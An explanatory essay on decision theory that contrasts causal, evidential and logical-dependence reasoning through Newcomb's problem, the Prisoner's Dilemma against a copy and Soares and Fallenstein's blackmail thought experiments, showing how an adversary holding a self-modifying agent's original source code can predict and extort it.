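# How an adversary can exploit a self-modifying agent by simulating its earlier, causal version

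## What are causal decision theory and self-modification?

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and aims ought to choose. Under causal decision theory, its standard modern form, an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. An agent that follows this rule and can rewrite its own program will often do better, by the rule's own measure, if it replaces the rule with another. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that even after this change, an adversary with a copy of the old program can use it to predict the agent and extort money, and that the agent will see no reason to protect itself.

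The agent in this argument could be a person or a firm, but a computer program is the clearest case because its decision procedure is written in source code that others can read and the program itself can change.

### Two formulas for expected utility

An act's expected utility is a weighted average. For each state S that the world might be in, one multiplies the utility of doing act A in that state by the probability of the state, then adds up the products. The quarrel is over which probability to use, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives both candidates. Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability:

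EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, which is P(S & A) divided by P(A). An evidential agent in effect asks how good the news would be that it had done A. Causal decision theory has a different term in the same place:

EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

A > S stands for the conditional "if the agent were to do A, S would hold". Robert Stalnaker suggested this formula in a letter to the philosopher David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. If the act has no influence on S, then P(A > S) equals P(S), even if the act and the state are closely correlated.

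A newer notation comes from Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from cause to effect. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write the causal quantity as E[U | do(A)], the expected utility when something outside the graph sets the act to A. The "do" operation cuts only the arrows that lead into the act, so setting the act changes only its effects. The evidential quantity is E[U | A], which keeps every correlation between the act and other variables.

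The causal and evidential formulas agree about most choices. Studying, for example, raises a student's chance of passing an exam and is also good evidence that the student will pass. The formulas can disagree when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. In a standard example, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) retell in *Functional Decision Theory*, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, while a causal agent smokes because abstaining can't remove a lesion. Lewis dismissed the evidential attitude as "an irrational policy of managing the news", and examples like this are much of the reason causal decision theory is well regarded. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent with enough self-knowledge would learn nothing further from its own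 act.

### Newcomb's problem

Causal agents seem to do less well in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box, or both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already set up the boxes and gone away. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

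Under the evidential formula, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking two is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box. A causal agent reasons from the fact that its choice cannot change what is in the boxes. If it assigns probability p to the million being there, one box is worth $1,000,000p and two boxes are worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it takes both, which is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so it usually leaves out the million and the causal agent gets $1,000.

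Causal theorists grant that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, since even an agent who finds the million would have had a thousand more by taking both boxes. The debate has gone on for over half a century. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues for taking one box when the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

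No uncanny predictor is necessary to produce the same conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs for the agent:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Now suppose the agent is a deterministic program, the other player is an exact copy of it, and both know this. A causal agent treats the copy's act as fixed, because its own act has no causal effect on the copy's. If it thinks the copy will cooperate with probability p, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting yields 1 more for every value of p, so the agent defects.

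The copy does the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1, but each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated. The causal comparison relies on the payoffs 3 and 0, which occur only when the players act differently, and two identical deterministic programs cannot do that.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that the prisoner's dilemma matches Newcomb's problem exactly. In his version, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other does not take his thousand. Because the prisoners are similar, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's. Lewis thought it rational to defect and take the thousand, however similar the prisoners are and however sure they are of deciding alike, because the other prisoner's choice does not depend on one's own.

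### Causal and logical dependence

Whether Lewis was right depends on what "turn on" means. An event E depends causally on an event C if intervening on C would change E. In this sense the copy's act is independent of the agent's, because an engineer who forced the agent's machine to output "cooperate" would not affect the copy's machine.

Two outputs can also be logically dependent, which means that the same computation or related computations determine both, even without causal contact between them. The acts of the agent and its copy are logically dependent because both are the output of the same function on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, though neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators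 happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

Ordinary causation explains why the two acts match, since the copying was a common cause of both. But when a causal agent evaluates its options, it cuts the link between its act and everything that led up to it, so it ignores a match that comes from a common cause. MacDermott and colleagues trace the disagreement to what it means to intervene on the agent's policy, the rule that assigns an act to each observation. The intervention could change what the source code compiles into only on this machine, which leaves the twin unaffected, or wherever anyone compiles it, which changes the twin too. Well before this work, Leslie (1991) proposed the word "quasi-causing" for how a person makes certain what an exact double in another part of the universe does, such as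 throwing a stone when he throws one.

Updateless and functional decision theory, two rivals of causal decision theory, take logical dependence into account. They therefore have to reason about what would follow if a deterministic function gave a different output, even though that output is as logically impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a satisfying account of such reasoning.

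### Predicting a program from its source code

To exploit logical dependence, an adversary needs a second instance of the agent's computation or some other way to determine its output. An adversary who has the source code can run the program or reason about it.

To run the simulation, the adversary places the program in a mock-up of the situation he has in mind, gives it the inputs it would receive there, and reads off the result. Lewis considered simulation the prime example of a predictive process, and thought the replica could be made of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus. If the program is deterministic and the inputs are right, the prediction is exact. The adversary doesn't need to understand how the program works. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that the method applies even to programs that are hard to interpret,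 such as large neural networks.

Two programs that simulate each other can loop forever, because each must run the other running itself. Cooper and colleagues build on Oesterheld's remedy, in which a program either cooperates without simulating its opponent, with some small probability ε, or simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. Eventually one of the nested simulations takes the first option, which ends the chain. An adversary avoids this loop if the agent he simulates does not simulate him.

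Reasoning about the code means treating it as a mathematical object and proving what it will output. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, and neither has to run the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S. Here S is the statement that both programs cooperate. Their code implies that if S has a proof, both will cooperate, so by the theorem S can be proved, and they do cooperate. For a large neural network, such a proof may be difficult or impossible to find.

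Real predictions would seldom be perfect, but the evidential and causal formulas can disagree even when the predictor is sometimes wrong. Lewis calculated how reliable it has to be. Let r be the sure gain from the tempting act divided by the amount that depends on the prediction. The formulas conflict whenever the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2. In Newcomb's problem r is 0.001, so the threshold is 50.05%, barely better than a coin toss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting always gains 1 and the other player's cooperation is worth 2, so r is one half and the threshold is 75%. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who matches the agent's act 90% of the time. Against that opponent, the evidential formula values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal agent still defects, because it counts defecting as a gain of 1 however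 accurate the opponent is.

Lewis's threshold counts any sort of evidence, though, so the smoking lesion would pass it too. A predictor differs in that her forecast comes from examining how the agent decides. People often have rough knowledge of this kind about one another. *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a post on Soares's blog Minding Our Way, gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who seems confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether he then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if he acts timidly, and if he acts boldly the interviewers laugh at him, which counts as a loss of $10. Once the interview has begun, timidity is never the worse choice. But a candidate who knows he will reason this way looks shy from the moment he walks in.

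### Choosing a decision procedure

Suppose an agent can edit its own program and learns about Newcomb's game a day before the predictor makes her forecast. Choosing which decision procedure to run is then a decision like any other, an observation that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Brian Skyrms. For each candidate program, the agent works out what would happen if it ran that program from now on, and it installs the one with the highest expected utility. Here, self-modification means that an agent replaces its own decision procedure with another. The original source code is the program as it stood before any such change.

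A causal agent can use the causal formula to decide whether to rewrite itself. If it leaves its program alone, the predictor will examine a two-boxer, and the agent can expect $11,000. If it rewrites itself to take one box, she will examine a one-boxer, and it can expect $990,000. The edit comes before the prediction and causally influences it, so the agent gives up causal reasoning about the boxes for causal reasons. A precommitment, an earlier step that binds the agent to a later act, would have the same effect without changing the program. One example is a contract with a large enough penalty for taking both boxes.

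Causal theorists can accept all this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that it can be rational to develop a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational, because the preparation and the act are different choices with different effects. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a theory whose followers should abandon it at the first opportunity is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice.

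The agent gains from the edit only if it makes the edit before the predictor reads its program. If she had read the program a day earlier and based her forecast on how that version would act, no later edit could cause the million to be in the box, so by the causal formula the agent would have no reason to become a one-boxer for that game. The agent's causal successor, the procedure a causal agent would turn itself into, remains indifferent to predictions based on earlier code. In Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein's test case, the blackmailer has the agent's earlier code.

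## What would a causal agent change itself into?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, two causal agents defect and get 1 each, though cooperation would have given them 2 each. A causal agent that foresees this game will want to rewrite itself, but only if it can do so early enough. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a timeline. At t=1 the agent may change its program. At t=2 someone copies it. At t=3 the agent and the copy may each change their program, and at t=4 they play.

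At t=1 the program has not yet been copied, so both players will run whatever version the agent chooses. If the agent doesn't change it, both players will be causal agents, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If the agent installs a program that cooperates with its copy, both players will cooperate and the agent will get 2. The causal formula counts the whole gain because the edit causes the copy's cooperation, so the agent makes the edit.

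Now suppose the agent failed to do this and reaches t=3 as a causal agent. It has the same preferences and can still make the same edit. But the copy now runs on a separate machine, so the agent can't alter the copy's program by altering its own. By the causal formula, becoming a cooperator therefore lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy does, just as cooperating does in the game itself. So the agent keeps its old program. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

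An edit made at t=1 must also be one that the agent won't undo at t=3. If the new program cooperated but still judged each further edit by the causal formula for that moment, it would turn itself back into a defector as soon as the copying was over. The agent must therefore change both its move in the game and the rule it will use to judge later edits.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the change between t=1 and t=3 as a drift in the agent's "optimization target", meaning its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. At t=1 the agent works out that the copy's act would change with its own edit, but at t=3 it holds the copy's act constant. Its preferences are the same at both times and it has learned nothing unexpected in between, yet it ranks the same two programs in opposite orders. The agent at t=1 can foresee this reversal and would accept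 some loss to prevent it.

### Theories that do not recommend themselves

Philosophers had noticed this kind of instability decades earlier. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, quotes a 1982 passage in which Brian Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world" and the choice of a decision theory for the whole sequence the "world decision problem". Skyrms observed that a rule applied to this problem might favour a conflicting rule. A rule that favours itself is called self-recommending. Soares and Fallenstein take the term from Skyrms and Meacham, and they credit Burgess (2004) with explaining why a causal agent would pay for the chance to precommit.

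Meacham states the test exactly, using comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem an agent might face. Given an agent's beliefs and values, a decision rule is self-recommending if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. Meacham sets aside agents who expect to forget what they know, acquire different values or stray from the rule, because even a good rule can look bad to them in advance. The causal agent at t=1 expects none of these and still ranks another rule higher.

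Causal decision theory can fail the test without any copy or predictor. In a case called Satan's Apple, which Meacham takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one by one, at shrinking intervals, so that he has offered every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. No single piece changes whether she accepts finitely or infinitely many, so as a causal agent she accepts each one and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had stopped after 100 pieces, she would have ended with almost 1. By the causal formula, Eve would therefore do much better with a rule that made her stop.

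Evidential decision theory has a similar problem. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Gibbard and Harper, both boxes are transparent. An evidential agent can already see the money, so its choice gives it no further evidence about what the boxes contain, and it takes both. Because the predictor foresees this, the agent usually finds only the $1,000. People who take only the first box whatever they see usually get the million. Before the game starts, the evidential formula therefore ranks their rule above evidential decision theory.

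How much this should count against a theory is disputed. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory are not self-recommending and argues that this tells against them. Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, says that a theory is in a sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, but adds that requiring this kind of consistency is a rather strict standard of rationality.

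Carlsmith (2021) gives a good reason for caution in *Can you control the past?*. If a powerful being paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worthwhile, but it would still be false. An agent's willingness to change its decision rule for a reward is likewise weak evidence that the new rule is correct. Carlsmith suggests limiting the argument to changes that are robustly beneficial, or to cases that are in some sense fair. The copying timeline is less open to this objection than Newcomb's problem, because its payoffs depend only on what the two players do, not on what kind of agents they are.

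Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also defend standard decision theory by arguing that Eve's trouble is her inability to bind herself to stop, and that rational agents who lack this ability can be exploited in certain situations. Meacham calls the general claim the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle because a problem in which Eve can bind herself gives her additional acts, which makes it a different problem. Her success there would not excuse her failure in the original.

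For a program that can rewrite itself, though, binding is an available act. Someone who accepts the Binding Principle could say that causal decision theory has succeeded once the agent has made its edit. Whether that is right depends on what the edited agent does.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, an adversary sets out to profit from a causal agent, a program that has grown rich on the stock market. The adversary is a researcher with a reputation for honesty who has obtained the agent's source code and can use it to predict the agent perfectly. He has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus will activate after a day unless the agent pays him $100 million before then. The researcher is very averse to risk, so he releases the virus only if he is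 quite sure that the agent will pay.

Once the virus is out, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses. Refusing cannot undo the release, so a causal agent pays. The researcher can predict this from the agent's code, so he releases the virus and collects the money. He would not have threatened an agent that was certain to refuse, so that agent would have lost nothing.

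If the causal agent can act before the researcher takes its code, it prefers to become an agent that refuses. He would find the precommitment in the code, which would cause him not to release the virus. An agent sure of the coming theft would pay any sum below $100 million to be able to bind itself.

The agent would want to bind itself to refuse even if the researcher sometimes made mistakes. Suppose that, with probability e, he releases the virus against an agent that will refuse to pay, and that the damage is exactly $150 million. The bound agent then expects to lose $150 million × e, while an agent that pays loses $100 million for certain. Binding is better if e is below two thirds. A researcher who stands to lose $150 million himself has a strong reason to keep e far below that.

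### The rule the agent adopts

An agent can make one general edit to itself instead of a separate precommitment for every blackmailer and predictor it might meet. At time t, it installs a rule that it will act in any later situation as it would have bound itself at time t to act there. In Soares and Fallenstein's equivalent formulation, the agent from then on chooses the act that was best according to the causal counterfactuals of time t.

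In the notation of Pearl's causal graphs, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

E[U | do(install π at t)],

where the expectation uses the agent's beliefs at t. When it later observes o, it performs the act that π assigns to o. An unmodified causal agent would instead work out E[U | o, do(act)] afresh at each moment. The installed policy can still respond to new information, but the agent no longer uses that information to reconsider which policy is best.

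Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* illustrates the difference with a game. A predictor called Omega tells a woman that tonight it will make 19 exact copies of her, and that tomorrow all 20 will play the game. Each player who cooperates gives every other player $2,000, and each player who defects gets $5,000. If all cooperate, each gets 19 × $2,000 = $38,000, and if all defect, each gets $5,000. Omega leaves her a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis.

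Suppose she follows causal decision theory and cares nothing about her copies' wealth. She should still read the book tonight, because her commitment will causally affect all 20 decisions. In the morning, her own decision won't causally affect her copies' decisions, and defecting will gain her $5,000 whatever they do.

The rule can also require an act that no longer brings any benefit. In counterfactual mugging, another of Oesterheld's examples, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. If Omega will base its prediction on a later version of the agent, precommitting to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A causal agent that makes the general edit beforehand will therefore pay the $100 after seeing tails. An evidential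 agent that had seen tails would keep the money, so the causal agent's successor isn't an evidential agent.

### Newcomb's problem with an edit at 7:00

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite itself at 7:00 and will play Newcomb's game at 9:00 against the predictor who is right 99% of the time. If she reads its program at 8:00, she will see whatever the agent installed at 7:00, so it installs a one-boxing program and raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000.

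If the predictor reads the program at 6:00, she sees the old version. She can still infer from it what edit the agent will make at 7:00 and what the edited program will do at 9:00, so her forecast may be just as accurate. But the edit comes too late to influence her, so the agent writes a program that will take both boxes in this game. She has foreseen this and has probably left the opaque box empty.

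Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a website that explains such topics, describes the causal successor in the same way.

At 7:00 the agent chooses a program with an exception for forecasts made before 7:00, even though a program that always takes one box would be simpler. By the causal formula, the exception is worth an extra $1,000 in every game to which it applies and costs nothing in the others.

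The answer changes if the agent can choose from fewer programs. Suppose it must either stay as it is or become an unconditional one-boxer, and it expects one game with a forecast made at 8:00 and ten with forecasts made at 6:00. Becoming a one-boxer gains $979,000 in the 8:00 game and loses $1,000 in each of the other ten, so the agent would give up its exception of two-boxing in the 6:00 games. An agent free to write any program could keep that exception and still one-box in the 8:00 game.

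### Causal dependence and the clock

Whether the forecast comes before or after the edit is only a rough guide to what the successor will do. Suppose the agent edits itself at 7:00, and at 8:00 the predictor decides what to put in the boxes by running a copy of the program saved at 6:59. The successor takes both boxes, because the edit had no effect on the saved copy and so none on the forecast. If the predictor had made the same forecast by watching the edited program, the successor would have taken one box. It treats two equally well-informed predictors differently because only one of them got her information from something the edit had influenced.

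A distant copy can have the same effect as an old one. If a duplicate of the agent is two light-hours away at 7:00 and decides at 8:00, no signal from the edit can reach it in time. The successor will treat the duplicate's decision as fixed, even though it lies in the future.

Sometimes a forecast depends on the edit only in part. Suppose the predictor normally uses the saved copy but, with probability c, throws it away and reads the current program. The agent never learns which she did, so it must act the same way in both cases. If p is the probability that she puts in the million when she uses the saved copy, the two programs are worth:

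- One-boxing: $990,000c + $1,000,000p(1 − c)
- Two-boxing: $11,000c + ($1,000,000p + $1,000)(1 − c)

With these stakes, one-boxing is worth more whenever c, the chance that the predictor will look at the new program, is greater than 1/980, or about 0.1%. Above that threshold, the agent will make itself a one-boxer.

Arbital places the causal agent's successor between causal and updateless decision theory. The successor acts as if it controlled whatever depends logically on its acts, but only if that thing is also causally downstream of the successor's creation. Further edits do not move this boundary. A successor created at 7:00 will judge any edit offered at 10:00 by the 7:00 counterfactuals, under which its current rule is already the best. Any new agents it builds will have the same boundary.

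The timing of the edit therefore matters. An agent that edits itself at 6:00 will cooperate with copies made of it at 6:30, but one that waits until 7:00 will not. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov describes a causal agent as gradually ceasing to care about events outside its future. Editing itself stops this loss but does not make the agent care again about what it has already stopped caring about.

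A causal agent cannot always edit itself early enough to influence a prediction. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. Even a causal agent with an unlimited ability to bind itself cannot influence that forecast, so it takes both boxes and gets only $1,000. A program faces a similar problem with anyone who has its original source code, such as the blackmailer in Retro Blackmail.

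## How does an adversary exploit the agent's earlier version?

In Retro Blackmail, the rich trading program from Counterfactual Blackmail meets the same researcher, with the same virus and the same demand. Soares and Fallenstein change two things. The researcher now holds the agent's original source code, and the agent can modify itself after he takes the code but before he decides whether to release the virus. Both sides know all of this. The events happen in this order:

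1. The researcher takes a copy of the original source code.
2. The agent may modify itself.
3. The researcher predicts from the original source code whether the agent will pay, and releases the virus only if he is confident that it will.
4. If the virus is out, the agent either pays $100 million to have it switched off or refuses and suffers $150 million in damage.

In millions of dollars, the agent gets 0 if the researcher never releases the virus, −100 if he releases it and the agent pays, and −150 if he releases it and the agent refuses.

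The patch is the modification that matters at step 2. It makes the agent refuse every demand from a blackmailer who holds its original source code. Without the patch, the agent will pay once the virus is out, as it does in Counterfactual Blackmail.

The researcher knows that the original program is a causal agent and that causal agents pay, but the agent can change before he makes his demand, so he must also predict whether it will. He can do this by running the original program in a simulation of the whole episode. He tells the simulated program about the theft and the virus, offers it the patch, and then shows it the demand. If it adopts the patch, it will refuse to pay, so he leaves the real virus alone. If it declines the patch, it will pay, so he releases the virus. Instead of running a simulation, he could identify the program's decision theory and work out what that theory recommends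 at each step. We assume for now that he predicts perfectly.

A program that would adopt the patch loses nothing, because the researcher can tell from its original source code that it would protect itself, and he looks for another victim. A causal agent has the same opportunity, but it declines the patch and loses $100 million.

### The causal calculation

At step 2 the agent has to consider what the simulated original will do. Let q be the agent's credence, or degree of belief, that the simulated original will adopt the patch. The payoffs in millions are:

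| | Simulated original adopts the patch | Simulated original declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent adopts the patch** | 0 | −150 |
| **Agent declines the patch** | 0 | −100 |

In the left column, the researcher expects a refusal and does not release the virus, so the agent loses nothing whether or not it has the patch. In the right column, he expects payment and releases the virus. An agent with the patch refuses and loses 150, while an agent without it pays 100.

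The simulation runs on code that is older than the agent's edit, so the edit can have no causal effect on it. A causal agent therefore uses the same q for both options:

- Adopting the patch: 0 × q − 150(1 − q) = −150(1 − q)
- Declining the patch: 0 × q − 100(1 − q) = −100(1 − q)

Declining the patch reduces the agent's expected loss by 50(1 − q), where q is the probability it assigns to the simulated original adopting the patch. Adopting is therefore never the better choice. If q is 0.5, the agent expects to lose 75 with the patch and 50 without it. If q is 0.9, it expects to lose 15 with the patch and 10 without it.

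A causal graph of the problem has two arrows leaving the original source code. One leads to the simulation, and from there to the researcher's decision about the virus. The other leads to the agent's choice at step 2, and from there to its response if the researcher makes the demand. When a causal agent cuts the arrow into its own choice, the simulation's side of the graph doesn't change, so the probability of the virus stays the same.

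The agent can also apply this calculation to the simulated original. Suppose it starts with q at 0.5 and finds that declining is better by 25. The simulated original is also a causal agent and will find the same thing, so the agent has reason to lower q. At q = 0.1, declining is better by 45, so the agent has reason to lower q further. It ends up almost certain that the simulated original will decline and that the researcher will release the virus. Both predictions are correct, but the agent still loses $100 million that a program with a different rule would have kept.

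The two options tie only at q = 1. An agent that is certain the simulated original will adopt the patch expects no virus, so it doesn't care whether it has the patch. If it also breaks ties in favour of the patch, it will adopt the patch, the simulated original will do the same, and the researcher will go away. The causal formula therefore allows the good outcome, but only with complete certainty. At q = 0.999, declining is better by $50,000. Even at q = 1, the agent would decline the patch if installing it cost a dollar.

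### Paying $49 million to avoid the patch

Soares and Fallenstein remark in a footnote that a causal agent expecting this kind of blackmail might not just decline the patch but pay $49 million to prevent it.

When q is 0, the agent is sure that the virus is coming, and expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. It would therefore pay any price below $50 million to avoid the patch. If it pays $49 million, it expects to lose $149 million in total, $1 million less than with the patch. For other values of q, it would pay any price below $50(1 − q) million, which is $25 million when q is 0.5.

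The causal formula requires a probability for what the simulated original will do, but it doesn't specify how to obtain it. Soares and Fallenstein say that the agent could consistently be certain that the simulated original will avoid the patch, depending on how one constructs the causal graph. This certainty is consistent because the agent's own choice confirms it.

Suppose the agent's programmers plan to install the patch tonight unless it pays them $49 million. The researcher includes this offer in his simulation and sees the simulated original pay. He concludes that the real agent will also be unpatched and will give in, so he releases the virus. Having already paid its programmers $49 million, the agent pays him another $100 million and calculates that it has saved a million dollars. If its program had let the installation go ahead, the simulation would have shown that, and the agent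 would have lost nothing.

### The calculation with logical dependence

When the agent considers the patch at step 2, it is still running its original program. The researcher runs the same program with the same inputs. An agent that takes logical dependence into account therefore reasons that its choice and the simulated original's choice must match. Only two cells of the table are left:

- Adopting the patch: the simulated original adopts it too, and the payoff is 0.
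- Declining the patch: the simulated original declines it too, and the payoff is −100.

Adopting is better by 100. The causal formulas give the same result if q is set to 1 for adopting and 0 for declining. The only disagreement is over whether q may differ between the two options. A causal agent uses the same q for both, because nothing it does at step 2 can affect the simulation.

The causal case against the patch relies on the cell worth −150, where the agent adopts the patch and the simulated original declines it. An accurate prediction makes that combination impossible, but it could occur if someone else interfered. For example, an engineer could wait until the agent has declined the patch and then secretly install it. The researcher, who has not foreseen this, would see the simulated original decline and release the virus. The agent would then refuse to pay, and both of them would lose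 $150 million.

The causal formula is therefore right about the engineer's act, which comes from outside the program that the researcher is running. But the formula treats the agent's own decision as if it also came from outside, when that decision is an output of the program.

Soares and Fallenstein draw a similar distinction in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Someone who can reprogram one player after the copying should make that player defect, but someone writing the program that both players will run should not make it follow causal decision theory.

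### Two arguments about the patch

Soares and Fallenstein write out each way of reasoning as an agent's inner monologue to show where the two differ. In both, the agent faces no threat yet but knows that it may face one later, and it considers a modification that would bind it to refuse all blackmail demands. It also knows that the blackmailers decide by working out what an instance of the agent, started from the original source code, would do.

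The first agent reasons that its decision now doesn't control what that instance does. If the instance binds itself to refuse, no blackmailer will come, and the agent's decision makes no difference. If the instance doesn't bind itself, the blackmailers will come anyway, and the agent will be better off paying than refusing. Binding itself can't help the agent and could lose it money, so it doesn't modify its program.

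The second agent observes that the instance will consider the same modification and, because it is an instance of the agent, will reach the same conclusion. If the agent binds itself, so will the instance, and anyone who studies the original source code will see that blackmail is pointless. If the agent doesn't bind itself, neither will the instance, and the blackmailers will come. The agent prefers the first result, so it makes the change.

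The two agents want the same thing and know the same facts about the blackmailers, but they disagree about whether the instance's choice is independent of their own. The first agent's argument by cases depends on that independence. Without it, an argument of this form can fail even if its reasoning about each case is correct. For example, a student might reason that he will either pass tomorrow's exam or fail it. If he is going to pass, he needn't study, and if he is going to fail, studying would waste an evening. This argument fails because studying affects whether he passes.

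A causal agent would spot the student's mistake, because studying causes people to pass exams. But it sees no mistake in its own argument about the patch, because the patch has no causal effect on which case it will be in. Its choice and the instance's choice are linked only logically.

### Logical dependence and managing the news

Soares and Fallenstein describe another case, Evidential Blackmail, that shows how the second agent differs from evidential agents, which Lewis accused of choosing an act because it would be good news. The losses are again 100 and 150, but this time the argument by cases is sound.

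The trading program has invested in a company whose chief executive is the subject of rumours. It assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay him $100 million if it received a certain message. He sends the message in two situations: if there is no scandal and he predicts that the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains this rule and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which situation has arisen.

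Once the message arrives, an evidential agent pays. Given the rule, paying would mean that there is no scandal and that the agent loses only 100, while refusing would mean that there is a scandal and that it loses 150. The researcher can predict this, so he sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. Before anything happens, such an agent can expect to lose

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million.

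An agent that refuses hears from the researcher only if there really is a scandal. Its expected loss is 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000.

A causal agent refuses because paying can't make a scandal go away. An agent that respects logical dependence also refuses. Its program helps determine whether the message arrives, since the researcher predicts from that program, but has no effect on whether the scandal happened. The second agent in the monologues therefore doesn't treat every correlation as something it can control. It adopts the patch in Retro Blackmail because the researcher decides whether to release the virus by working out what the agent's program will do.

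### Why an earlier offer does not help

In the order of events above, the researcher steals the code before the agent can edit itself. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent would decline the patch against Retro Blackmail even if it were offered before the theft. The agent does, however, protect itself against Counterfactual Blackmail if it can act before the theft.

Suppose the program starts running at 6:00, someone offers it the patch at 7:00, and the researcher breaks in at 8:00. If he copies the program as it is at 8:00, his copy will include any edit made at 7:00, and the case is no different from Counterfactual Blackmail. But suppose he takes an archived copy of the program that started at 6:00. The archive won't include the edit, so the edit can't change what he learns from it. Although the theft still lies in the future at 7:00, the agent makes the same calculation with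 q as before and declines the patch. (It might have a causal reason to delete the archive, which is a different kind of protection.)

Offering the patch even earlier makes no difference. The program can't decide anything until it is running, and by then its original source code already exists. From the moment it starts, a causal agent treats whatever someone might deduce from that code as beyond its influence. Its programmers could have changed the original code before 6:00, but the agent would consider any offer it receives too late to affect those deductions.

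The general edit that turns a causal agent into its causal successor also leaves it open to exploitation. If the agent makes that edit at 7:00, its new policy of refusing blackmail covers only blackmailers who read its code after 7:00.

Let v be the probability that a blackmailer who has the original source code releases the virus. The edit at 7:00 cannot causally affect v, so a policy of paying is worth −100v and one of refusing is worth −150v. Paying is better for every v above zero. The successor will therefore refuse to pay $100 million to one blackmailer but agree to pay the same sum to another with an identical virus, because the second read an older version of the source code.

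The successor will also decline any later offer of the patch, because it keeps using the counterfactuals of 7:00. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a causal agent, and any procedure it would turn itself into, will see paying this blackmailer as the best available action.

### The agent remains free to change

The researcher has no control over whether the agent modifies itself. He doesn't block the patch, threaten to punish the agent for adopting it, or restore an earlier version. Running a copy of the old program leaves the real agent as able to change as before. If the agent were the kind of program that would adopt the patch, the researcher would see this in the simulation and could not successfully blackmail it.

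The agent stays exposed because it judges that it is too late to do anything. It sees no benefit in adopting the patch, since this can't affect what the simulated original does, and it sees a possible harm, since the original may decline the patch and the virus may then go off. On the logical calculation this judgement is wrong, because if the agent adopts the patch, the simulated original does too, and then there is no blackmail.

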